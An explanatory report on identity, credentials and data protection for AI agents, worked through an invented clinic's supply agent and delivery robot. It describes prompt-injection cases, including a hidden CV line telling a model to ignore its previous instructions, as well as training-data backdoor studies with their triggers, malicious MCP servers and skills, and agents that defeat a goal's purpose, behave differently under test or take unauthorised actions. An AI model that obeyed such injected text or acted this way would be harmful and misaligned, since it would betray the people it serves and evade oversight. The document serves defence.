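# Digital identity and data security for AI agents and robots

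## What must be protected when an AI agent acts for someone

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. A tool is any program, service or machine that the agent can call, such as a mailbox, a database, a payment system or a robot. An agent can send an email itself, whereas a chatbot only drafts it for a person to send. Fisher wrote in *Back to the Future* (2026) that businesses and their customers are deploying agents rapidly. An agent is of little use without access to accounts, money and files that belong to someone else.

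Two older fields are relevant to that access. Digital identity concerns how a computer system establishes which person, program or machine it is dealing with. Data security concerns who can read, change or pass on information. Most methods in both fields assume that a person, or a program with fixed behaviour, is at the other end of the connection, and agents fit neither description well.

### From the nurse's request to the robot's delivery

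The examples from here on use an invented clinic. It runs an agent that reads supplier email and the appointment list, orders supplies for up to €500, and sends a delivery robot to the wards. One Monday, a nurse writes to the agent that the second ward is low on wound dressings and needs more before Thursday.

Before the agent acts, the clinic's system has to check that the message comes from the nurse, not from a visitor at an unlocked terminal, and that someone in the nurse's job is allowed to request supplies. The agent then opens the appointment list to estimate how many dressings the ward will use. The list includes patients' names and the reasons for their visits, but the agent needs only a count of procedures. The database must therefore determine which program is requesting the data, whom it is acting for, and how much of each record the task requires.

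Next the agent searches the mailbox for current prices. The clinic has to keep strangers from reading those messages. It also has to consider who wrote them, because anyone with the address can send a message that the agent may read. The agent picks an offer and places an order for €310. The supplier needs to know that the order really comes from the clinic and that the clinic will pay. The clinic needs to know that the order stays under €500 and that its books will show both the nurse who asked for the purchase and the agent that made it.

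When the dressings arrive, the agent instructs the robot to take them to the ward. The robot must check that the command comes from the clinic's agent, that nobody altered it in transit, and that it is not an old command sent again. During the delivery, the robot's cameras record patients in the corridor, and somebody has to decide who may see this sensitive data. At each of these points, it matters who is acting, with whose authority, and on which data.

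### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

An identity is a set of attributes that singles out one party in a given context. This definition is close to the one in the *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). "The clinic's supply agent" is an identity, and anyone can claim it. Authentication means checking that a party is who it says it is, and authorization means deciding what an authenticated party may do. The nurse's login authenticates the nurse, and a separate rule authorizes nurses to request dressings but not morphine.

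Authentication at login shows only that somebody has a password, device or key that the clinic has registered to an account, so a thief who has the key also passes. A credential is anything a party presents to prove its identity or rights, such as a password, key, certificate or token.

The stronger credentials rest on pairs of keys, which are large numbers with a mathematical link between them. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. To sign an order, the agent's software first computes a hash of it, a string of fixed length however long the order is. With a good hash function nobody can feasibly work back from a given hash to an input that produces it, or find two inputs that share one. The software then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The receiver, under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, checks the signature with the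 claimed signer's public key and the same hash function. If *m* is the order and H the hash function, the agent computes

*s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*))

and the supplier, on receiving a message *m′* with the signature *s*, accepts it only if Verify(public key, H(*m′*), *s*) succeeds. Should somebody change "5 boxes" to "50 boxes" in transit, H(*m′*) no longer matches H(*m*) and the check fails. The supplier can also keep the signature as evidence for a third party of who signed, as Chen, Moody and colleagues (2023) note in their summary of the standard.

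A signature does not hide the order or stop an eavesdropper from recording the message and sending it again, which is called a replay attack. Encryption keeps the order secret. The sender can guard against replay by including a nonce, a value it never repeats with the same key, so that the supplier can detect and reject the copy.

The supplier still needs a reason to believe that a given public key belongs to the clinic, and a certificate provides one. A certificate authority, an organisation that both sides trust, issues a digital document that ties a name to a public key, and signs it with its own private key. A token is a short digital document, usually signed and valid for less time than a certificate, that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. One of the clinic's tokens might allow its holder to read the supplier's price list until noon. Many tokens work for whoever presents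 them, which makes them worth stealing. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

All of this works for software as well as for people, but the rules lag behind. NIST's glossary defines a "subject" broadly enough to include a device or a piece of software, but the guidelines it belongs to, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, July 2025), limit the term to natural persons. Seven months later, a draft concept paper for NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), addressed agents. It consisted largely of questions to the public, such as what metadata an agent's identity needs and whether that identity should last or end with the task. By late October, NIST had got only as far as a blog post on design principles, *Design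 Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

### How an agent differs from ordinary software

A conventional stock program might order twenty boxes whenever the shelf count falls below five. An auditor can read that rule, and an administrator can grant permission for that order alone. The clinic's agent has no such rule. Its model works out the steps during the task, and may decide to compare three suppliers, split the order or ask for an invoice. This makes it hard to apply the principle of least privilege, which is to give a party only the access its present task needs. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent when the actions it will need to take can't be fully predicted at deployment, and they leave the question open.

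Someone can also redirect the agent by placing instructions in text it reads, which is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Practitioners call this attack indirect because the candidate has no direct access to the system. At the clinic, the obvious route is supplier email. A message that looks like a price list could include an instruction to attach this week's appointments to the reply.

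Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, the attack to which the post's title compares it. In SQL injection, which is nearly thirty years old, someone types a database command into a web form that expects something else, such as a surname. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the form's input as a command. A language model has no equivalent guarantee, because it receives the clinic's instructions and the supplier's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will fully eliminate prompt injection, and advises designers to limit what a system can do if an injection succeeds.

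He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program tricked into using its rights for someone who lacks them. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated users' code, had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing information.

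Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler holding some rights from the company and others from the user, while its requests to open files did not specify which to use. His remedy was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user could then pass the compiler only access the user already had. This works when a programmer can specify which authority each step should use. An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding the clinic's rights is more vulnerable than the compiler, because the model determines which instruction to follow, based on text from mixed sources. Capabilities would still limit what the agent can reach, but they would not prevent it from misusing access it legitimately holds.

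### The six agencies' guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance it wrote with the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies sort the risks of agentic AI into five classes.

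Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its work needs, as when a calendar bot can read everyone's meetings. Design and configuration risks come from how a system is set up. For example, a system that checks permissions only when it starts will keep relying on permissions that are out of date. The agencies' category of behaviour risks includes deception, prompt injection, and agents that meet the letter of a goal but defeat its purpose, such as an agent told to maximise a server's uptime that switches off security updates to avoid reboots. Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, where one agent's invented answer becomes another's input. Accountability risks arise because it is hard to reconstruct what happened. Logs are long and scattered, and an investigator cannot simply rerun the episode because identical prompts can produce different actions.

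The classes overlap. The agencies' hypothetical scenario of a procurement agent, which they classify under privilege, involves most of them. An organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and stop questioning them. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that nobody had rated as a serious risk. Through that tool, the attacker can use all the agent's permissions, and alters contracts and approves payments with carefully worded requests. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because the agent performs each step under its own trusted identity, so the organisation is slow to notice.

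The clinic's agent is similar to this one but smaller, and the last step would work there too. Suppose an injected email persuades it to buy €480 of dressings from a fraudulent shop. The agent signs the order with its real key, the certificate is valid, and the sum is under the limit, so every check succeeds. A verified identity shows who acted, but not whether the action was right. The same problem appears in the agencies' example of a software-update agent, which involves no forged or stolen credential. An insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because it has broad write access. No improvement in identity checks would have caught either mistake, but the checks are still necessary because without them nobody could trace the order or cut off the agent that placed it.

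ASD's ACSC and its partners say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process could be cut before automating it. Read literally, these limits rule out much of the clinic's plan. Ordering dressings may be low-risk, but an appointment list with names and reasons for visits is clearly sensitive, and a robot moving among patients is hard to call low-risk. The clinic could come closer to complying by giving the agent a daily count of procedures instead of the list.

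The agencies do not seem to expect everyone to keep to that limit, because the same document recommends human approval for high-impact actions and special credentials for privileged ones. The NCSC's own summary in May, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, gave a test that is easier to apply. It said that an organisation should not yet deploy an agent if it cannot understand, monitor or contain what the agent does. In August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC issued interim advice, with formal guidance still to come. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the advice explicitly covers higher-risk deployments and recommends running such agents in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) with access only to what the task requires. The advice also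 warns organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards.

### Threats over an agent's life

The threats change as the clinic moves from choosing a model to switching the agent off.

| Stage | What the clinic does | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Chooses the model, its training data and its tools | Someone poisons the data or plants a malicious tool |
| Identify | Gives the agent its own keys and certificate | A thief copies a long-lived or shared key and poses as the agent |
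| Authorize | Sets what the agent may read, buy and move | Permissions are too broad, or outlive the reason for them |
| Run | Lets the agent read email, place orders and send the robot | Prompt injection redirects the agent |
| Test | Attacks its own system to find weaknesses | The agent behaves differently under test than in daily use |
| Retire | Revokes the agent's credentials, that is, cancels them before they expire | A forgotten key still opens the database |

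Testing has its own row in the table, but it should happen both before and after launch. ASD's ACSC and its partners want evaluations to continue as long as developers work on the agent. They also recommend a registry of authorized agents to deal with forgotten keys. Staff periodically compare this registry with the agents actually running. Systems should refuse any agent or key not in the registry.

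## Preparing the model, its training data and its tools

People outside the clinic made most parts of its agent. One company trained the model, somebody else wrote the program that connects it to the mailbox, and that program depends on dozens of packages by other people. Identity checks would not catch a fault in these parts, so the clinic has to check them before it gives the agent any keys. It also has to decide what the model may learn from, since a model trained on patients' records can later repeat them to people with no right to see them.

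### Signing a model and checking it at loading

A model that runs on the clinic's own computers arrives as a folder of files. The largest hold the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Others hold its settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the short pieces that the model processes. Researchers also call these pieces tokens, but they are unrelated to access tokens. Changing any of these files can change what the model does.

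Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers the whole folder with one signature. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The producer's software computes the hash of each file, writes all the hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest:

manifest = [(name₁, H(*f*₁)), …, (nameₙ, H(*f*ₙ))]

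*s* = Sign(private key, manifest)

The signature goes into a separate file, so the producer does not have to repackage the model. At the clinic, the loading software first checks the signature on the manifest against the producer's public key. It then hashes every file again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. If any hash differs, the software should refuse to load the model. The signature check is necessary because anyone who replaced the weights could have replaced the manifest too.

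The clinic should do this each time it loads the model, not only after the download. Sharif notes in an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force, that an encrypted connection protects a model only in transit. Someone with access to the clinic's server could swap the weights months after the download.

A producer can sign with an ordinary key or certificate, or use Sigstore, a set of tools and services for signing software. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an identity provider and the signature is tied to that login, so the producer has no long-lived key to guard. According to Google (2025), a public log records the signatures, so anyone can search for signatures on malicious files. The clinic still has to specify whose signature it expects, because attackers can sign models under their own names, and a check for any valid signature would accept them.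 The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes both a claimed identity and the provider that vouches for it.

In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues called the format ready for adoption. The supporting software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "Alpha" when it was released that October.

A valid signature shows only that a certain party signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. Google's guarantee assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised. If an intruder alters the weights before the producer signs them, the altered model will still have a valid signature. If the clinic rents a model over the internet, it never receives the files, so proving which model answered a request requires other methods.

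### What a bill of materials lists

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software and how they depend on one another. If researchers find a flaw in a library, the clinic can search the SBOM instead of every machine. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of the minimum contents an SBOM should have for an AI system, grouped into seven clusters.

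| Cluster | Examples of entries |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Author of the bill, date, version, author's signature |
| System-level properties | Components, data flows, outside services |
| Models | Producer, version, hash, predecessor model, training methods |
| Dataset properties | Origin, collection method, hash, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | Firmware, libraries, link to a hardware inventory |
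| Security properties | Access controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | Robustness results, uptime, time to resolve incidents |

These entries supplement those for ordinary software, which are covered in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). CISA published it in July with partners from several countries, and it replaces an older US list.

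A bill of materials is only as reliable as the information its author has. Sharif objects that the common formats document a model's lineage without any cryptographic proof. The G7 list partly meets this objection by including hashes and the author's signature, but a signature under "trained on licensed medical text" shows who made the statement, not whether it is true. An author without access to the model file is supposed to enter its hash as unknown. For a rented commercial model, the clinic could therefore lack the one entry it could have checked for itself.

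The G7 elements are voluntary, and the group says that a bill of materials is not sufficient unless it feeds into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, sets the same condition in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The G7 group also considered an entry for how much an AI system decides on its own, but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways. This is a gap for buyers of agents, since the same model is far more dangerous with a purchasing tool than without one.

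### How much poisoned data does an attacker need?

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data. The attacker often aims to create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, even a small percentage is an enormous amount of text, so the threat seemed unlikely.

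Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then a trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data. They ran each set-up three times, producing 72 models in total.

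The study measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text, which was 0.00016% for the largest model.

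Headlines about "250 documents" often omit the limits of these results. Making a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but it does not let an attacker steal anything. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

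A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested something much closer to the clinic's worry in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text, 0.1% of which was poison, then post-trained each model on clean data to operate a computer through typed commands. The poison was designed to make the models download and run a script from the attacker's website in response to a trigger, which could be as ordinary as any file path containing the word "anthropic". The most effective poison was plain prose, such as a note about a software change which mentioned that a certain kind of folder calls for that script.

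When a request contained such a path, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command in about half of single attempts. With 32 attempts per request, it issued the command at least once for 92.7% of the test requests. It never did so on a standard set of requests without the trigger, and its capability test scores matched a clean model's, so the clinic could evaluate such a model thoroughly and still miss the malicious behavior.

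This attack needed far more than 250 documents. With 250, Hu and colleagues measured a 0% success rate in every set-up they tried. With 2,500, they got 1.4% in a single run that used a rare string as the trigger, but a run with 50,000 got only 0.8%, which suggests that figures this small are partly noise. The 0.1% poisoning rate behind the main result is roughly half a million documents. So the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found seems to hold for simple behaviour but has not yet been shown for an agent's actions. Success also rose at each step from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which is a concern because commercial models are much larger.

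Whether an attacker could get that much text into a training set is another matter. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined public comment sections as a way in. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 sampled web pages. When they simulated the insertion of poisoned comments, 71.9% survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use. Multiplied together:

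0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is 0.13% of pages. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to post on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. Half a million documents would take more than 350 million pages. The estimate also overstates what an attacker could do, because it assumes they can post on every page with a detected comment system. Graf and colleagues also found that post-training removed more of the poison's effect in larger models, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. Their poison only nudged the model to favour one brand over another, which may explain the difference.

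The clinic can do little about web text that a developer collected years ago. It has more control over fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to the clinic's work. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) gives reason to doubt that many good examples will cancel the effect of a few bad ones. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, showed the planted behaviour at most 4% of the time after fine-tuning on 100,000 poisoned examples alone. When the training data also included 100,000 clean examples, about 500 poisoned ones were enough to plant the behaviour, though 400 were not. In other runs, 1,500 poisoned examples still had a strong effect among 400,000 clean ones. With only 500 poisoned examples, adding enough clean data did lower the rate, but the clinic can't count on this because it won't know how many poisoned examples it has.

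Fine-tuning is safer when developers record where each example came from, keep a hash of the approved set, and leave out text that strangers can write, such as supplier email. Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. A backdoored model's attempt to download a script does no harm if its environment blocks the download.

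The delivery robot needs similar care. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts remote updates and datasets shared between robots in the same layer of its safety model, and points out that faults in one layer rarely stay there. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes dataset security as unchanged from purely digital AI. The clinic can therefore use the same signatures and provenance records for the robot's model, although a poisoned model could cause a collision.

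### Vetting tools and pinning their versions

An agent usually reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools and data sources. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. Agents can also load skills, which are text files with instructions for a kind of task. MCP servers and skills both work with whatever access the agent has, and strangers publish many of them.

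In September 2025, somebody uploaded an MCP server called postmark-mcp to npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. The server let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery company. According to Koi Security, the firm that exposed the attack, the publisher had copied the code of Postmark's real project from another site and kept it working for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the publisher a blind copy of every email. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* put the package's downloads at 1,500 a week. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and advised users to remove it and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

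ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. These dates cast doubt on Koi Security's claim that developers had come to trust the tool as part of their daily work. If the dates are right, the attacker built a respectable-looking history of 15 releases in two days.

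If the clinic's agent had used this package, a stranger would have received every order and any patient details in the messages. Checking Postmark's official documentation would have prevented this, because the company had never published an MCP server on npm. Staff would also have seen the extra recipient if they had tested version 1.0.16 with a dummy mailbox. Before installing a tool, the clinic should confirm who publishes it, read the code or pay someone to do so, and watch where it connects when it handles fake data.

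A marketplace listing is a poor substitute for these checks. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November an attacker used the marketplace of Cursor, a coding tool, to distribute an extension that explored the host computer and tried to open a hidden connection from it.

Once the clinic has approved a version, it should pin it, which means configuring the system to run only that version. Pinning would have protected a user of version 1.0.15 from the extra line in 1.0.16. But pinning a program often leaves its dependencies, the packages it relies on, free to change. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports on tests at Corelight, a security company. Over five weeks, one of Corelight's MCP servers ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, even though its version number was fixed and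 nobody changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed, including the one that handles cryptography. The launcher had pinned the server but fetched its dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the environment. Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers and found a similar weakness in the recommended installation steps for 23 of them.

The remedy is a lock file, which lists every package, including the dependencies of dependencies, with its exact version and hash. Corelight installed five servers once from such files, turned off update checks and launched the installed copies directly. Over two weeks and 457 starts, no package changed. But frozen software also misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. James Lagermann, who ran the tests, has the servers he maintains checked for vulnerabilities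 every night and updates them the next morning if the check finds any. A small clinic may not manage that, but it needs someone whose job includes deciding when to update.

The software must also enforce the pin. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that AIR Security disclosed in September. Four major coding agents fetched the approved version of a plugin by its hash but never checked that the code they ended up with matched that hash.

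With skills, a version number is not enough, because a skill's text can tell the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address. In June 2026 a security firm, AIR, demonstrated this with a harmless skill of its own. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by AIR's count, reached 26,000 agents. AIR then changed the content behind the link. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the case through public records and explains that the scanners could not catch the harmful text because it did not exist when they ran. He also warns that AIR sells security products, which is a reason to treat the 26,000 figure with some caution. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes criminals using a similar delay. They cloned skills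 and later added code to steal credentials, and one family of these skills was downloaded 1.7 million times. The clinic should keep its own copy of everything a skill refers to, and block skills from loading instructions from elsewhere.

### Differential privacy

None of these checks protects the people whose data was used in training. A model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them when prompted. Even if it never does, it may respond slightly differently to a record it has seen, and an observer can use that difference to guess whether the record was in the training data. If a model was trained on the files of a cancer ward's patients, knowing that someone's record was among them reveals their diagnosis.

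The simplest protection is to leave patient records out of the training data, and an agent that orders dressings does not need them. If the clinic wants to fine-tune a model on past appointments to forecast demand, removing names helps only a little, because a date and an unusual procedure may be enough to identify someone.

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced its basic form in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let *D* and *D′* be any two datasets that differ in a single record. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set *S* of possible results,

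Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means more privacy, and when ε and δ are both 0, the record makes no difference. Practitioners set δ far below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure with a larger δ could publish a few records in full and still meet the definition.

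The meaning of ε becomes clearer from the side of an observer who sees the finished model and wants to know whether a certain patient's record was in the data. Take δ = 0, and let the observer start out undecided, at 50%. Write *p* for the probability of this model if the record was in the data and *q* for its probability if it was not. By Bayes' rule, the observer's new confidence that the record was used is

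0.5*p* / (0.5*p* + 0.5*q*) = 1 / (1 + *q*/*p*)

The definition also applies with *D* and *D′* exchanged, so *q*/*p* is at least e^(−ε), and the confidence is at most

1 / (1 + e^(−ε)) = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

An observer who starts out 50% sure that a person's record is in the training data can become at most 73% sure at ε = 1 and 99.97% sure at ε = 8. For an observer who starts at 1%, the limits are 2.7% and 97%. These limits describe the worst case, in which the observer may know every other record, and real attackers usually learn much less. But a clinic that uses ε = 8 is relying on attackers being weaker than the theory allows.

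### Training with clipping and noise

Training normally works by small corrections. The software takes a batch of examples, computes for each a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change the weights to reduce the error on that example, and moves the weights by the average. One unusual record can produce a very large gradient and leave a trace in the model. Abadi, Chu and colleagues adapted the procedure in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Their method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), repeats these steps:

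1. Pick a random batch, giving each record the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Compute the gradient *g* of each record separately.
3. Clip it: if its length ‖*g*‖ exceeds a limit *C*, shrink it to length *C*. With *C* = 1, a gradient of length 5 becomes a fifth as long and keeps its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add to each coordinate random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ*C*.
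5. Divide by the expected batch size and move the weights by the result.
6. Update the running total of ε for the chosen δ, and stop before it passes the budget.

Clipping ensures that no record can shift the sum by more than *C*, and the noise is large enough to obscure a shift of that size. Choosing the batch at random adds protection, because an observer can't be sure that a given record was used in a given step. More noise gives a smaller ε but makes the model less accurate. Large batches reduce this loss of accuracy because the same noise is spread over more records, but they need more computing power.

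Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025, with DP-SGD from the start. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the bound above is 88% if one ignores the tiny δ. Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with passages from the training data.

The loss in quality was large. Google compared VaultGemma with non-private models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored about 11%, against about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, Google's non-private model of the same size. The gap was much smaller on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, where VaultGemma scored about 68% and Gemma 3 1B about 74%. This pattern makes sense because the training procedure treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail.

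A model this weak is unsuitable for the clinic's agent. A more practical plan is to take a strong public model and use DP-SGD only when fine-tuning it on the clinic's records. This protects the patients, but not the people whose data trained the original model.

The clinic must also decide what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so information that recurs in many sequences has weaker protection. Likewise, if the clinic treats each appointment as a record and a patient has 40 of them, the guarantee for that patient weakens from ε to as much as 40ε. The clinic should therefore count all of a patient's appointments as a single record. For the same reason, differential privacy does not solve the problem of poisoning. It limits the effect of one planted document, but for 250 of them at ε = 2 the limit is a factor of e^500, which is too large to be useful.

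### Training together without pooling the data

One clinic may have too few appointments to train a useful forecasting model. Several clinics could train one together, but sending all their records to a central computer would create an attractive target for attackers and perhaps break the law. With federated learning, the records stay at each clinic. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2017) presents a version in which a server sends the current model to the participants. Each participant trains it for a while on local data and returns the changed weights. The server averages them, giving more weight to participants with more records, and starts the next round.

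The records stay at the clinic, but the updates it sends to the server can reveal them. Suppose that a clinic computes its update from a single patient's record, and that a layer of the model computes *y* = *Wx* + *b* from an input *x*. For each output *i*, the gradient for the weights in row *i* equals the gradient for *bᵢ* multiplied by *x*. The server receives both gradients, so wherever the gradient for *bᵢ* is not zero, it can divide the first by the second to recover *x* exactly, and *x* may be the patient's record itself.

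*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) describes how to reconstruct training data from its gradient. The method starts with random dummy data and adjusts it until it produces the same gradient as the real data. For small batches, this recovered recognisable images and much of the original text. Larger batches and deeper models make reconstruction harder but not impossible. Updates that average over many records and many steps reveal less, but a clinic sharing them cannot easily tell how much less.

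Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any one of them. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues described a practical method in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). Every two participants agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose that clinics A, B and C have the updates 4, 7 and 1, and that the secret numbers are 10 for A and B, 3 for A and C, and 6 for B and C. They send:

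- A: 4 + 10 + 3 = 17
- B: 7 − 10 + 6 = 3
- C: 1 − 3 − 6 = −8

The server adds these up and gets 12, the same as 4 + 7 + 1. Real systems do this for millions of numbers at once, using arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that each message on its own looks random. If B loses its connection after the others have sent their messages, its secret numbers no longer cancel out. The participants therefore give one another encrypted shares of their secrets in advance, so that enough participants can help the server remove the uncancelled numbers.

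The protection from secure aggregation depends on the number of honest participants. With only two clinics, either can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. A server that colludes with all clinics but one can recover the remaining clinic's update in the same way. The sum can also reveal a rare record. To limit this risk, the clinics can clip their updates and add noise before masking them, which combines secure aggregation with differential privacy but reduces accuracy.

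Secure aggregation also makes poisoning harder to detect, because the server sees only the sum of the clinics' updates and cannot reject one that looks very different from the rest. Some later protocols require each participant to prove cryptographically that its update stays below a certain size. This stops a single clinic from overwhelming the others, but a small, carefully built backdoor would still pass the check.

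## Giving an agent its own identity and credentials

The clinic's agent needs its own name, and a credential to prove that the name belongs to it, so that the database, the suppliers and the delivery robot can distinguish it from other programs and from the nurse. If the agent used the nurse's password, the database would log the agent's queries under the nurse's name, and the clinic could not lock out the agent without locking out the nurse too.

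### What the identifier names

"The agent" can mean a model, a product built around the model, one running copy of that product, or the work on a single task, so an identifier needs to specify which one it refers to. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving identifiers to instances, such as one chat session with a model, and linking each to facts about the system behind it. The paper compares this to aircraft, where an identifier singles out one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other 747s. A user could then look up the system's safety certifications, and an investigator could find out whom to contact after an incident.

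| The identifier names | Example at the clinic | Use to an investigator | Risk to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | A version number | Finds other systems that may share a fault, but not who ran this one | Very low, because many customers use the same model |
| The deployed product | "Clinic supply agent" | Finds the responsible organisation | Shows what the organisation buys and from whom |
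| A running instance | The copy that started at 8:00 on Monday | Finds the copy, its computer and its settings | Links everything that copy did |
| A task | Monday's order for dressings | Finds the steps of one order | Shows the purpose of one order, but does not link it to others |

Suppose the clinic runs two copies of its agent and only one of them has read a malicious email. If both copies order under the same product name, the supplier's records won't show which orders to distrust. Giving each copy its own identifier solves this, but if a copy works for one person over a long time, its identifier also identifies that person, much as a name would.

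Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of an agent looking for a flight that suits its user's medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets the user to a job interview without the employer finding out. No single company needs to know all of this, but companies that see the same identifier can combine what they know. Flanagan also points out that a service can often check that an agent has permission for an action without learning who gave it.

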